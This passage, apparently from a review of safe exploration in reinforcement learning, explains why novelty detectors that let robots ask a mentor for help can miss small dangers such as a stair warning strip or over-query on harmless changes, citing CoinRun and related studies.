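A detector can wrongly label a dangerous state familiar or a harmless one new, and avoiding both errors is hard with raw images. Suppose the robot's camera image has 10,000 pixels. A warning strip at the top of the stairs changes 25 of them, and sunlight on a wall changes 5,000. If each affected pixel changes by one unit, the strip moves the image a distance of √25, or 5, and the sunlight about 71. With a threshold below 5, the robot detects the strip but also asks for help whenever the light changes. With a threshold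 between 5 and 71, it misses the strip and still asks for help when it sees the sunlight. Trinh and colleagues suspect a similar problem in CoinRun, where the coin takes up very few pixels.

Learned features can remove the effect of sunlight, but they can also remove the strip. In the CoinRun training levels, an agent could earn the reward by always going right, without representing the coin. Two levels that differ only in the coin's position may then be almost the same distance from everything the agent has seen, which is the error that no finite c covers.

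The CoinRun result counts against the argument of Plaut and colleagues that recognising unfamiliar states is easier than constructing a good encoding, because a detector misses any change that its features leave out. The results of Sun and colleagues are more encouraging, because changing only the training method cut the miss rate for CIFAR-10 by more than half. Trinh and colleagues recommend working on the features, and conclude that the rule for asking must suit how the agent was trained.

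Another remedy is to give the rule both the features and the raw image. Among the rules that Danesh and colleagues trained on the test tasks, those given the raw observation did better in 15 of 19 environments. But these rules could learn which differences mattered because they were trained with the expert on the new tasks, whereas a robot that has never encountered a staircase has had no such training.

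Mistaking a harmless novelty for a dangerous one is less serious than the reverse, since the worst result is usually an unnecessary query. The mistake can even help. In the maze, Xie and colleagues' classifier marked every region off the route to the goal as irreversible, including regions the agent could leave, but the agent had nothing to do there anyway. But a delivery robot with the same classifier would ask for a reset every time it had to take a parcel to a new part of the building.

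The robot can learn from a false alarm, because it stores the mentor's answer and does not need to ask again nearby. A missed danger is harder to correct, because only the algorithm's random queries can reveal an error in a state that the robot classifies as familiar. In the one-dimensional example, the robot made such a query on about 3% of its steps, so it would pass through the misjudged state about 31 times, on average, before it asked there.
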